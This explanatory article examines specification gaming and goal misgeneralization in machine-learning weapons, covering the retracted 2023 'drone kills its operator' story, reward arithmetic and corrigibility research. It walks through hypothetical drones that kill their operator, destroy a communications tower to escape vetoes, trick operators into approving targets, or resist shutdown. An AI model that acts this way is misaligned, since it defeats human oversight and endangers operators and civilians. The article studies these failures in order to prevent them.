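# Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization in weapons that use machine learning

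## How do specification gaming and goal misgeneralization differ from a malfunction?

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are two ways a system built by machine learning can go wrong even though every part of it works. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software gets its behaviour from examples or practice instead of from rules that a programmer writes. A system that games its specification does well on the measure of success its designers gave it but defeats their purpose. A system whose goal misgeneralizes keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the designers' goal only during training. Both terms come from research on AI alignment, which *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes as the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values.

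Much of that research concerns game-playing agents and chatbots, but armed forces have also put learned components into drones, aircraft and planning software. A learned weapon is any weapon in which a component trained on data, or by trial and error, helps to find, choose or attack targets. Whether gaming and misgeneralization belong with familiar malfunctions, such as duds and jammed guns, depends on what goes wrong in each, and that depends on how a learned component acquires its behavior.

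### Labels and rewards

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives on its target) from the late 1980s, homes in on radar signals and does not use machine learning. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the older autonomous weapons that behave predictably because they run simple tracking functions. An engineer chose the cue the Harpy follows, and anyone who knows that cue can work out how to defeat the weapon, for example by switching off the radar.

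Nobody chooses the cue that a learned component uses. In supervised learning, people collect examples and label them, marking one picture as a missile launcher and another as a tractor. A neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength (the "weights"), guesses a label for each picture. The training algorithm repeatedly compares the network's guesses with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next guess closer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the early layers of an image network may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects, without anyone coding those features by hand. A target recogniser is a network trained in this way to identify what a weapon's sensor detects.

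Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labels. The system acts, usually in a simulator, and a program assigns a number, called the reward, based on what happens. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. The result is a policy, a rule that determines what the system does next based on what it observes, such as banking right when an enemy aircraft is in a certain position and the system is flying at a certain speed. The designers specify the reward for winning but leave the system to learn how to win.

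Labels and rewards define success in training, and a written instruction can do the same for a system built on a language model. All of these are called the specification.

A specification scores a system only on the situations included in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two different settings of a network's weights can do equally well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the built-in biases of the network and the learning method, and partly on luck, such as the random weights it started from. An excellent training score therefore doesn't show what the system has learned. This becomes a problem under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training, as they often do in war.

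### Where the learned parts are

A learned component can be a target recogniser in the seeker, a policy that flies or manoeuvres the vehicle, or an agent that plans operations and picks targets at an earlier stage.

Object-recognition networks are already used in combat. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives the most detailed public account. It describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a small Nvidia computer on board. The computer reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf object-recognition network, which the drone uses to search for and select targets by itself. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no link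 to an operator.

Other Russian drones leave more decisions to people. An operator of the cheap Molniya picks the target, and software steers the last stretch. According to CSIS, the software follows a moving, high-contrast object that the operator has locked onto, even if jamming cuts the link, but does not classify it. This crude function is also the more common one. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancet. In an account in The Strategist, the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov claims that newer Molniya and Geran drones add onboard target recognition.

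Ukraine also uses AI in its drones. Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, reported on a Ukrainian company that fits attack drones with AI image recognition. Such systems recognise, track and navigate, but according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, they typically do not find, select and engage a target on their own. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a possible exception, based on a claim by the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that Kyiv has not confirmed. He said that ten Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" cut their communications near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and killed Russian soldiers without a human taking part in the final decision.

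Policies that fly aircraft have reached flight tests. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 with a human pilot in the cockpit who can take over by flipping a switch. In August, Ryan (2026) reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that another converted F-16 had used infrared sensor data to guide itself into intercept positions against a T-38 jet. Agents trained in simulation now fly the Swedish Gripen E in trials of combat beyond visual range, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* treats mock dogfights at close range as routine for AI.

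*US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that the uncrewed YFQ-42 fired live missiles in tests in December. These firings do not show that software decided to launch the missiles. Under current US concepts of operation, according to Small Wars Journal, AI may help detect, identify and prioritise targets, but a person decides whether to engage them.

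Software that plans or proposes targets is also in service. Using public data for 2019 to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the American Project Maven and the Israeli Lavender as deployed, and Scale AI's Defense Llama as only demonstrated. Such systems can influence a lethal decision without carrying it out. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Kakissis reports a warning from Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that AI might be taking the lead in battlefield decisions as early as next year.

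No fielded weapon appears to be publicly known to use a reinforcement-learning policy for its firing decisions. The V2U comes closest to autonomous decision-making, and the learned component that CSIS identifies in it is a recogniser. This is only weak evidence that no such weapon exists, because manufacturers disclose so little. CSIS notes, for example, that ZALA Aero, which builds the Lancet, advertises better target recognition without naming the software behind it. For now, anyone looking for a badly chosen reward in a weapon has to look mainly in simulators and on test ranges, whereas flaws that a recogniser learned in training could already be present in weapons at the front.

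### One drone, four failures

A drone sent to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites might have a camera, a recogniser trained on labelled pictures and a flight policy trained in a simulator.

A malfunction occurs when a part or a program fails to do what engineers designed or trained it to do. For example, a crack in a drone's camera blacks out half the picture, and the drone flies past a launcher. Mechanics replace the camera and the drone works again. Other drones of the same model, with undamaged cameras, never had the problem.

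On another day every part is sound, but it is foggy, and the training pictures came almost entirely from clear weather. The recogniser's outputs are little better than guesses, so the drone wanders or dives at a boulder. This is a capability failure, which means the system can no longer do the task in a new situation. New hardware of the same kind will not help, and every copy of the drone has the same weakness. Shah and colleagues produced a clear example in a simulated world. When they flipped an agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent.

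There may be a real example on film. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* mentions footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last minute and hits a pile of debris. (A plain software bug or a faulty sensor could produce the same film, so it may equally be a malfunction.)

In another version of this example, the fault is in the score. The simulator's developers want to reward the destruction of missile sites, but destruction is hard to model, so they award a point whenever a site's radar goes silent. In the simulator, as in real life, crews switch off their radars when an attacker comes near. Training settles on a policy that flies at each site until the radar goes quiet, then turns away with its weapons unused and heads for the next site. Air forces do value an hour of silence from enemy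 radars, but the order was to destroy the sites. Nothing has broken, and nothing about the situation is new. The drone behaves at the front just as it did in the simulator, where it scored highly.

This is specification gaming, which Ji and colleagues define as exploiting loopholes in the task specification without achieving the intended outcome. When the specification is a reward, researchers usually call it reward hacking. Ji and colleagues attribute it to designers rewarding a proxy that is easy to measure but leaves out part of what they care about. The loophole can also come from a bug in the simulator or a badly chosen training environment. An image recogniser can have a faulty specification even if its training involves no reward. If the analysts who labelled its training images marked inflatable decoys as launchers, a network that reproduces their labels perfectly will send drones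 after the decoys.

Suppose the programmers then fix the score. The simulator now gives reward only for destroyed launchers, and it makes no errors. But its designers have parked two generator trucks beside every launcher, close enough for one warhead to destroy all three. A policy that targets launchers and one that targets generator trucks therefore earn the same reward on every run, and training happens to produce the one that targets trucks. In deployment, the drone encounters a missile site that runs on grid power instead of generator trucks. A field hospital a few kilometres away has two generator trucks. The drone evades the air defences, finds the hospital and hits it accurately.

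This is goal misgeneralization, which Shah and colleagues describe as a learned model behaving as though it were pursuing an unintended goal despite correct feedback throughout training. The trucks were a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the designers meant. A recogniser could learn the same shortcut if every training photograph labelled "launcher" had a generator truck in the corner.

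Fog and the missing trucks are both cases of distribution shift, but they differ in how much of the drone's ability survives. In fog the drone cannot find a launcher. On the day of the hospital strike a launcher stood in plain view, and the drone had all the skills it needed to attack it. Shah and colleagues include this retained ability in their definition of goal misgeneralization. They also point out that a system competently pursuing the wrong goal can do much more harm than an incompetent one. A drone that cannot find its target will mostly waste a warhead, though over a town that warhead could still harm people.

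Real incidents can be hard to classify this way. CSIS recounts a reported case from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, formed a circle and then attacked. The recogniser may have been unable to tell civilians from soldiers in that setting, which would make this a capability failure. It may instead have found people and vehicles as its developers had trained it to do, in which case the specification failed to distinguish civilians from soldiers. An operator may also have been involved, since V2Us intercepted in the following two months still carried modems. Investigators could not tell which explanation is right from film of the attack, but they might be able to from the training images and their labels.

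### Why researchers speak of misalignment

Ji and colleagues sort most alignment failures into reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. "Misalignment" is the usual word for both, but people use it loosely. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* calls an AI system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. By that definition, the drone in the fog is also misaligned, and perhaps even the one with the cracked camera.

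For weapons, it is more useful to call a system misaligned only if it is able to do what its makers wanted but uses that ability for something else. A sharper recogniser and better flying would help the drone that fails in fog, but the same upgrades would make the drone that heads for generator trucks hit hospitals more reliably.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake as harm that the system did not know it would cause. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A footnote extends "knowingly" to cover even a learned "instinctive" bias, so a bias towards generator trucks would seem to qualify. The paper separates the two categories because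 standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk from mistakes, while misalignment needs further defences.

None of this vocabulary is settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control over AI under "risks from malfunctions", alongside ordinary reliability problems. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that goal misgeneralization and reward hacking can be hard to tell apart in a particular case.

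Neither failure requires a conscious machine. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, which they say requires no internal representation of the goal and no "desire" to pursue it. People already talk this way about heat-seeking missiles without supposing that a missile wants anything. Some experts still dislike this language. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one participant attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model" and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another accepted the phrase "pursuing a goal" even if the goal does not arise as a person's would. For the drone at the hospital, the choice of words changes little, because the engineers who investigate the strike will find the same cause either way, a simulator that placed generator trucks beside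 every launcher.

These failures don't require malice either. The policy that silenced radars had no concept of an order to disobey, although "gaming" and "hacking" suggest a cheat who knowingly bends the rules. Training made behaviour that earned points more frequent, and flying at radars earned points. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), common definitions of misalignment share only the idea of goals or behaviour that people did not intend or do not want, and in that sense it would be no surprise to find artificial agents misaligned to some degree. An argument that AI will disempower humanity depends on a much stronger sense of the word, and a drone that bombs generator trucks does not demonstrate misalignment in that sense.

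## What was said in 2023 about a drone that attacked its operator, and what was withdrawn?

The best-known example of a weapon gaming its reward comes from a talk in London in May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites and attacked the operator who sometimes told it to hold fire. On 2 June he withdrew the claim that the Air Force had run any such simulation, but still said a drone could plausibly behave that way.

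### Three paragraphs in a conference report

The Royal Aeronautical Society held its Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May. Newspapers later quoted the account in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by two of the society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater. They gave Hamilton three paragraphs near the end of a very long article, under a heading about whether Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, is already here.

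In Hamilton's account, the drone's mission was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final go or no-go. The drone earned points by destroying sites, and a no-go kept it from earning them, so Hamilton said it killed the operator. When the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton concluded that nobody can talk about AI and autonomy without talking about ethics.

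If a simulator had produced this behaviour, it would be a clear case of specification gaming. The Air Force would have wanted the drone to destroy only the sites the operator approved, but the score would have counted every site destroyed.

It was also plausible that Hamilton had run such a test. He had worked on software that takes over an F-16 to stop it flying into the ground. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, he also led the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a hub for testing drones and autonomous aircraft. The phrase "simulated test" is Robinson and Bridgewater's, but they also quote Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation" and "We trained the system". Reporters who thought he was describing real work had read the article correctly.

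### From screenshot to retraction

The society's report drew little attention for several days. Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI* dates the report to 26 May and the first widely shared screenshots of it to 31 May. Many of the posts left out that the events had supposedly happened in a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) reproduces a tweet that people shared hundreds of times. The tweet tells the whole story in five short sentences without mentioning a simulation, although the attached screenshot did mention one.

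News sites picked up the story on Thursday 1 June. Vice's article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to a Channel 4 fact-check that also collected similar headlines from Insider and Fox News. According to the notes at the end of Vice's rewritten story, the editors put quotation marks around "kills" at 8:37 that evening and stressed that no actual person had died. At 12:55 the next morning they changed the story again because the Air Force had denied running the simulation, and at 7:30 they added that Hamilton said he had misspoken.

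Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson at the Pentagon, told Insider that the Air Force had not conducted "any such AI-drone simulations" and that the colonel's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context" and "meant to be anecdotal". She also told other outlets, including Vice and Full Fact, that the scenario was a hypothetical thought experiment.

The War Zone was not sure that this settled the matter. Its reporter pointed out that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, perhaps one run entirely on a computer. Hamilton's own statement, which the society added to its report on 2 June, removes most of that doubt, because he was in charge of testing there. A sceptic can still suppose that the Air Force pressured him, and Channel 4 and Full Fact both acknowledged that they could not check every simulation the US military had run. But the only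 known source for the story has withdrawn it, and nobody has produced a log, a document or a colleague's account that supports the original version.

### What Hamilton kept

In its update, the society said that Hamilton "mis-spoke", that the rogue drone was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI "in this way (real or simulated)". It quoted him as saying that "we've never run that experiment" and that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome". He repeated this to Fox News and added that the example illustrated real challenges with AI.

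Hamilton withdrew his claim that the event had happened, but not his judgement about what could happen. The Air Force's explanation differed slightly from his. In a first statement, Stefanek blamed the way others had used Hamilton's words, while Hamilton blamed himself. His version fits the quotations better, because "We trained the system" is a strange way to introduce a hypothetical in any context.

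Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disputed the part of the story that Hamilton did not withdraw. He told DefenseScoop, in *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), that he didn't think it could have happened as Hamilton described, and that he expected the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons to catch anything like it. The two men may have been answering different questions. Hamilton's remark makes sense as a claim that a drone designed with that score might well attack its operator in that situation. Shanahan was talking about whether the Pentagon would let such a design reach the field. Both could be right if the review is competent, but neither man's remarks can establish that it is.

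### Where did the thought experiment come from?

If the story came from outside the military, someone there presumably told it before Hamilton did, but Full Fact looked for its origin and could not find it. When DefenseScoop asked for more information or an interview with Hamilton, an Air Force spokesperson replied only that the service had quickly clarified his statement. Hamilton does not appear to have explained the episode in public since.

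Other accounts make the story's origin less clear. A caption in Demarest's *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) says the thought experiment came "from the service". Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told DefenseScoop that it was an example of the Defense Department taking AI safety seriously. His remark is odd because the department had borrowed the story. Shanahan first guessed that Hamilton was recounting a discussion among people around a table, of the kind that military planners often hold.

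Vice suggested that the story resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment it credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003. Bostrom imagined a very powerful AI told only to make as many paperclips as possible. It gathers ever more resources and removes anyone who gets in the way. Hamilton's drone also removes a person who is in the way of its objective. But Bostrom's example has no operator with a veto, no points and no communications tower. Nothing shows that Hamilton's story came from it, and the story's author is still unknown.

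### How the correction travelled

Some outlets led with the denial. The BBC headlined its report *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* and opened with the colonel's error. On 5 June, Tuquero (2023) rated the claim false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*. She checked an Instagram video in which a popular YouTuber described the drone as having "a mind of its own".

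Others printed the original claim along with a denial. The Irish Times (2023) carried a story from the Guardian's news service that begins with an official claiming that the drone decided to "kill" its operator. Stefanek's denial on behalf of the Air Force comes eight paragraphs later, but the story does not mention that Hamilton, the source of the claim, retracted it. The Guardian published the retraction as a separate article on 3 June, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts that article in *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*.

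Several headlines were more misleading than the articles beneath them. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* includes both the denial and Hamilton's correction, but only in its last few paragraphs. Even Vice's replacement headline, preserved in a screenshot in Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023), was ambiguous: "USAF Official Says He 'Misspoke' About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test". It could mean that he got some details of a real test wrong. The Daily Beast's *Air Force Now Claims Its Simulated AI Drone DIDN'T Try to Kill* reports the retraction under a title that casts doubt on it. The most misleading of these headlines was TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, which reports an actual death and omits the simulation, although the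 article mentions one.

Sandboxx concluded a few weeks later that the public had largely ignored the correction. That may be true, but Sandboxx gives no readership figures for the original story or the corrected one. Shanahan thought the damage was done, but also noted how quickly several retractions appeared.

Later retellings can include the correction and still rely on the story. In an investigation for The War Horse later in 2023, Stratton and Kehrt tell the drone story first, then report that the Air Force never ran the experiment, and then stress that Hamilton still thought it plausible. Both points are accurate. Retellings can also add details to the correction. Willison (2023), a programmer who had quoted the society's report on his blog on 1 June, added a note saying that the thought experiment was "intentionally designed" to show how things could go wrong. His page was still online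 in late November 2026. Hamilton referred to plausible scenarios and likely outcomes in his statement, but did not say what the unknown author intended.

### What a thought experiment can show

The story's incentive problem remains after the retraction, as a simple example shows. Suppose a mission has ten missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator vetoes three. A drone that obeys scores seven. If the drone may fire whenever it receives no veto, it can score ten by killing the operator first and then destroying every site. A five-point penalty for killing the operator would reduce that score to five, less than the drone would get by obeying. But a drone that first destroys the communications tower would still score ten, because the penalty doesn't cover the tower.

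The numbers are made up, but the flaw does not depend on them. Whenever a score counts vetoed targets and the drone has some cheap way to escape the veto, the highest-scoring behaviour is to escape it. The second half of the story adds something useful too, which is that a penalty for one escape route does nothing about the others. Hamilton was right that nobody needs a simulator to see this. Finding such a flaw on paper is also much cheaper than finding it later, and this is the best case for Horowitz's view that the episode should *increase* confidence in the Pentagon. (The confidence can only extend to flaws that somebody thought of.)

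The arithmetic doesn't show how often a real drone would behave like this. A drone that never happens to fire at its operator in training never learns that doing so raises its score. It might try this in nearly every training run or in one run out of a million. The arithmetic also doesn't show how many engineers would write such a score, or how many would miss the problem when they watched the results.

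As Hamilton first told the story, a learning system found one loophole during training, then a second after its trainers closed the first. Even one real simulation like that would have shown that training can find these strategies, though not how often. In the corrected version, there were no training runs and whoever made up the story thought of both loopholes, so it is not evidence of what a learning system does.

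Real cases of reward hacking can fill only part of that gap. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May 'Kill' Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* reports Hamilton's correction but says that OpenAI had already seen agents "acting the same way" in 2016. In that experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game got points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets as they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored 20% higher than human players without finishing the race. This is good evidence that training can find loopholes that designers missed. But the game had no operator who could overrule the agent, so it is not evidence that an agent will attack one.

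Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, drew a similar distinction in comments to DefenseScoop. He said that reinforcement-learning agents often behave in surprising ways, and gave the example of a Tetris-playing agent that paused the game just before it would have lost. But he thought that this rarely involved an agent gaining some higher understanding and "turning on its controller". Hamilton's phrase "started realizing" suggests that the drone understood its orders and rebelled, but it would need no more understanding of orders than the imagined policy that silenced radars.

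*US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes a July test in California in which an AI-enabled drone launched an AIM-120 missile. A human controlled the decision to fire, as in Hamilton's story. This similarity does not make the story's ending more likely, because the ending depends on how the software earned its reward in training and on what the drone could do after a veto.

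## What would have to be true for a learned drone to attack its operator?

Hamilton's drone attacks its operator because it scores higher with the operator gone. Whether a real drone would have the same incentive depends on details he did not give, such as what the drone does when it receives no message and what its simulator contained. An invented mission, slightly more detailed than the earlier one with ten missile sites, shows which of these details matter.

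### What a veto costs the drone

Suppose ten targets appear during a mission and the drone scores 10 points for each one it destroys. It fires at every target it finds unless the operator vetoes the strike, and the operator approves six and vetoes four. If the drone obeys, it scores 60. If it kills the operator first, it uses one missile to do so and has enough left for only nine targets, but nobody vetoes any of them, so it scores 90.

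The attack gains 30 points, so a penalty for killing the operator deters it only if the penalty is larger than 30. Destroying the communications tower also takes one missile and still scores 90, because the penalty does not cover it. The trainers could penalise that too, and then attacks on the antenna and the power supply. Alternatively, they could change whether the drone treats silence from the operator as permission to strike, or how many points it receives when the operator vetoes a strike.

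| Design | Obey | Kill the operator first | Destroy the tower first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every kill pays 10 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| The same, with a penalty of 40 for killing the operator | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| Silence means no permission, and a lock enforces it | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only approved kills pay | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Every kill pays 10, and so does every obeyed veto | 100 | 90 | 90 |

The lock is a separate, hand-coded program that releases the weapons only when an approval arrives, and the learned policy cannot change it. Once the operator is dead or the tower is down, no approval can arrive and the drone earns no reward. The simulator has to include the lock too. If engineers add it only to the finished aircraft, the policy may already have learned to attack the operator, and the lock will not stop the drone from ramming.

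If the lock prevents a drone from firing without its operator's approval, a jammed drone would return with its missiles unused, because jamming blocks the operator's messages just as destroying the communications tower would. Forces that expect jamming therefore have a reason to let their drones fire without approval. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in late 2025 had no link to an operator at all. That removes the incentive to attack an operator, but only because no operator can veto the drone's strikes.

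Rewarding only approved kills also makes both attacks worthless. However, the policy would now score 10 more points for each of the four vetoed targets if it got the operator to approve them, for a total of 100 across all ten targets. The lock creates the same incentive. A policy might learn to show the operator a tractor from the one angle at which it looks like a launcher, and a farmer could be killed as a result.

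When obeying a veto earns the same reward as a kill (10), the drone gains nothing by misleading the operator in either direction. Any reward above 7.5 is enough to make obeying worth more than 90. If the reward is above 10, however, a veto is worth more than a kill, and the drone gains by proposing targets that the operator is sure to refuse, such as ambulances. This is dangerous because a tired operator might approve one.

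### The conditions behind the attack

For training to produce the attack in Hamilton's story, all of these have to hold:

- The score pays for kills that the operator did not approve.
- The weapon treats silence as consent.
- The simulator contains an operator or a tower that the policy can detect and destroy, and destroying it stops the vetoes. In a simple simulator, a veto may be a signal that the program sends at random, with no person or building behind it. A large war game with friendly troops and radio masts on the map is riskier.
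- Training involves enough trial and error to find the move. Suppose an attack takes five particular choices in a row, with ten options each time, and each mission offers one chance to make them. Random behaviour would produce the attack about once in 100,000 missions, so a million simulated missions would contain about ten.
- Training credits the policy with the results of the whole mission. Killing the operator earns nothing at the time, and the extra points come from later targets. A policy scored on each shot separately would get no encouragement to do it.

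Some of these conditions are easy to meet with current methods. Sandia Lab News (2026) describes drones at an American national laboratory that learned by reinforcement to work together to make pursuing drones crash into each other, which cleared the way to a base. Training can evidently teach drones to remove obstacles to their goal, though here the pursuers were opponents and the researchers wanted the crashes. Christian Llanes told Sandia Lab News that getting the desired behaviour takes a lot of "reward shaping", which means adjusting the reward until training produces that behaviour. A reward that needs so much adjustment is easy to get wrong, but the people adjusting it see many bad runs before a drone flies.

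A target recogniser on its own meets none of the conditions. It is trained on labelled pictures, with no reward for kills and no operator who could veto anything. Its answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, so it cannot learn that an early action increases the reward for later ones. It could still mistake the operator's van for a launcher, and the weapon might then attack the van and kill the operator. That would be a recognition error, and better training pictures might prevent another. Hamilton's story is about a policy that learned to run a whole mission, including the decision to fire, and no fielded weapon is publicly known to use such a policy.

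### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a proxy reward, which training uses, with the true reward, which captures what the designers want. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

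$$J_{proxy}(\pi) < J_{proxy}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{true}(\pi) > J_{true}(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if moving from one policy to another can improve the proxy score and make the real outcome worse. In the invented mission, let $\pi$ be obedience and $\pi'$ be killing the operator. The proxy gives them 60 and 90. Suppose the air force's true values are 60 for an obedient mission, 0 if the drone does nothing, and −1,000 if it kills its operator. The two rewards then rank $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

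A reward that leaves something out is not always hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy reward that counts the attic and bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner would prefer.

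Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is much stricter, because it also covers policies that act at random. They prove that, across all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Suppose the trainers impose a penalty of 100 for attacking either the operator or the tower. The proxy now gives 60 for obeying, 0 for doing nothing and −10 for killing the operator, which is the right order. But a policy that obeys in nine missions out of ten and kills the operator in the tenth has an average proxy score of 53, which is better than doing nothing, and a true value of −46, which is worse. The proxy and the true reward are therefore still a hackable pair.

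Almost any practical score for a weapon will therefore be hackable, so hackability alone is a poor warning. In the example, plain obedience still scores 60, so training that works well should not settle on behavior that scores 53. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable score is far from certain to be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately used imperfect rewards and saw hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues also conclude that to prevent hacking, designers have to limit which policies are possible, limit how strongly training optimizes the reward, or avoid rewards altogether. The lock takes the first approach by making it impossible to shoot without approval, whatever the score.

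### Can a machine be made indifferent to its off switch?

A veto is a small version of an off switch, and theorists have studied when a machine would interfere with one. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, even though its goals would normally give it a reason to resist. In the paper's model, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent tries to maximise its normal utility (a number for how good an outcome is by its own goals) if they don't press the button, and a separate shutdown utility if they do.

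Soares and colleagues prove that if shutdown is worth too little to the agent, there are cases in which it will accept a loss to keep people from pressing the button. If shutdown is worth too much, the agent will accept a loss to get them to press it. The invented drone has the same problem when it gets less than 7.5 points or more than 10 for obeying a veto. In the simplest version of the model, making shutdown worth exactly as much as the best the agent could do otherwise removes both incentives. They note that a nearby value may be enough when the agent loses something by interfering, which is why 8 points per veto works for a drone that must use up a missile to attack the operator.

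A fixed payment fails once the agent's prospects change. An agent that was indifferent in the morning has a reason to resist shutdown in the afternoon if things have gone unexpectedly well. A method called utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues adapted from Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the payment for each first action $a_1$:

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1].$$

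Here $U_N$ is the normal utility, $U_S$ is the shutdown utility and $E$ is the expected value. The agent receives $f$ on top of $U_S$ when somebody presses the button, so it expects the same total whether or not anyone does. It will shut down when told to, and it won't give up any normal utility just to change the chance of being told.

As an unwelcome side effect, the agent also won't give up anything to keep the button working. If it builds other machines, it will make no effort to ensure they obey a shutdown command. A drone of this kind would have no reason to bomb the tower to stop vetoes, but it would fly through the tower's cables if that were the shortest route.

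Another flaw is that the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. Building an arm that presses the button after tails is worth 10 by the agent's calculation, because the button then stays unpressed only after heads.

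They also reject the approach that Hamilton's imaginary trainers took. They argue that a penalty leaves the agent with the same reason to escape correction, so it will look for ways the penalty does not cover. If a toaster design burns the bread, they write, nobody should fix it by adding a cooling element. They found no design that met all their requirements and left the problem open. A later paper, *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), instead defends giving an AI the goal of being shut down. It argues that such a system would press its own off button if it had access to one, and that the risk of it manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. That risk would be harder to dismiss for an armed drone that could not reach its own button, since misusing its weapons would be an effective way to get people to switch it off.

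All of this concerns agents that can plan. Soares and colleagues say that simpler machines are straightforward to shut down with a button, and that the problem arises when an agent can consider disabling the button or deceiving the people in charge of it. Such an agent wouldn't need a million practice missions to discover that destroying the communication tower would keep the operator's orders from reaching it. A drone that can't plan could still learn to attack the tower by accident.

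### Learning from interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied agents that learn by practice, so their work is a closer match for Hamilton's drone. They assumed the reward is correct and asked whether human interruptions could still teach an agent the wrong lesson. In their example, a warehouse robot earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The interrupted trips earn nothing, so the robot has more reason to stay indoors than its owner intended.

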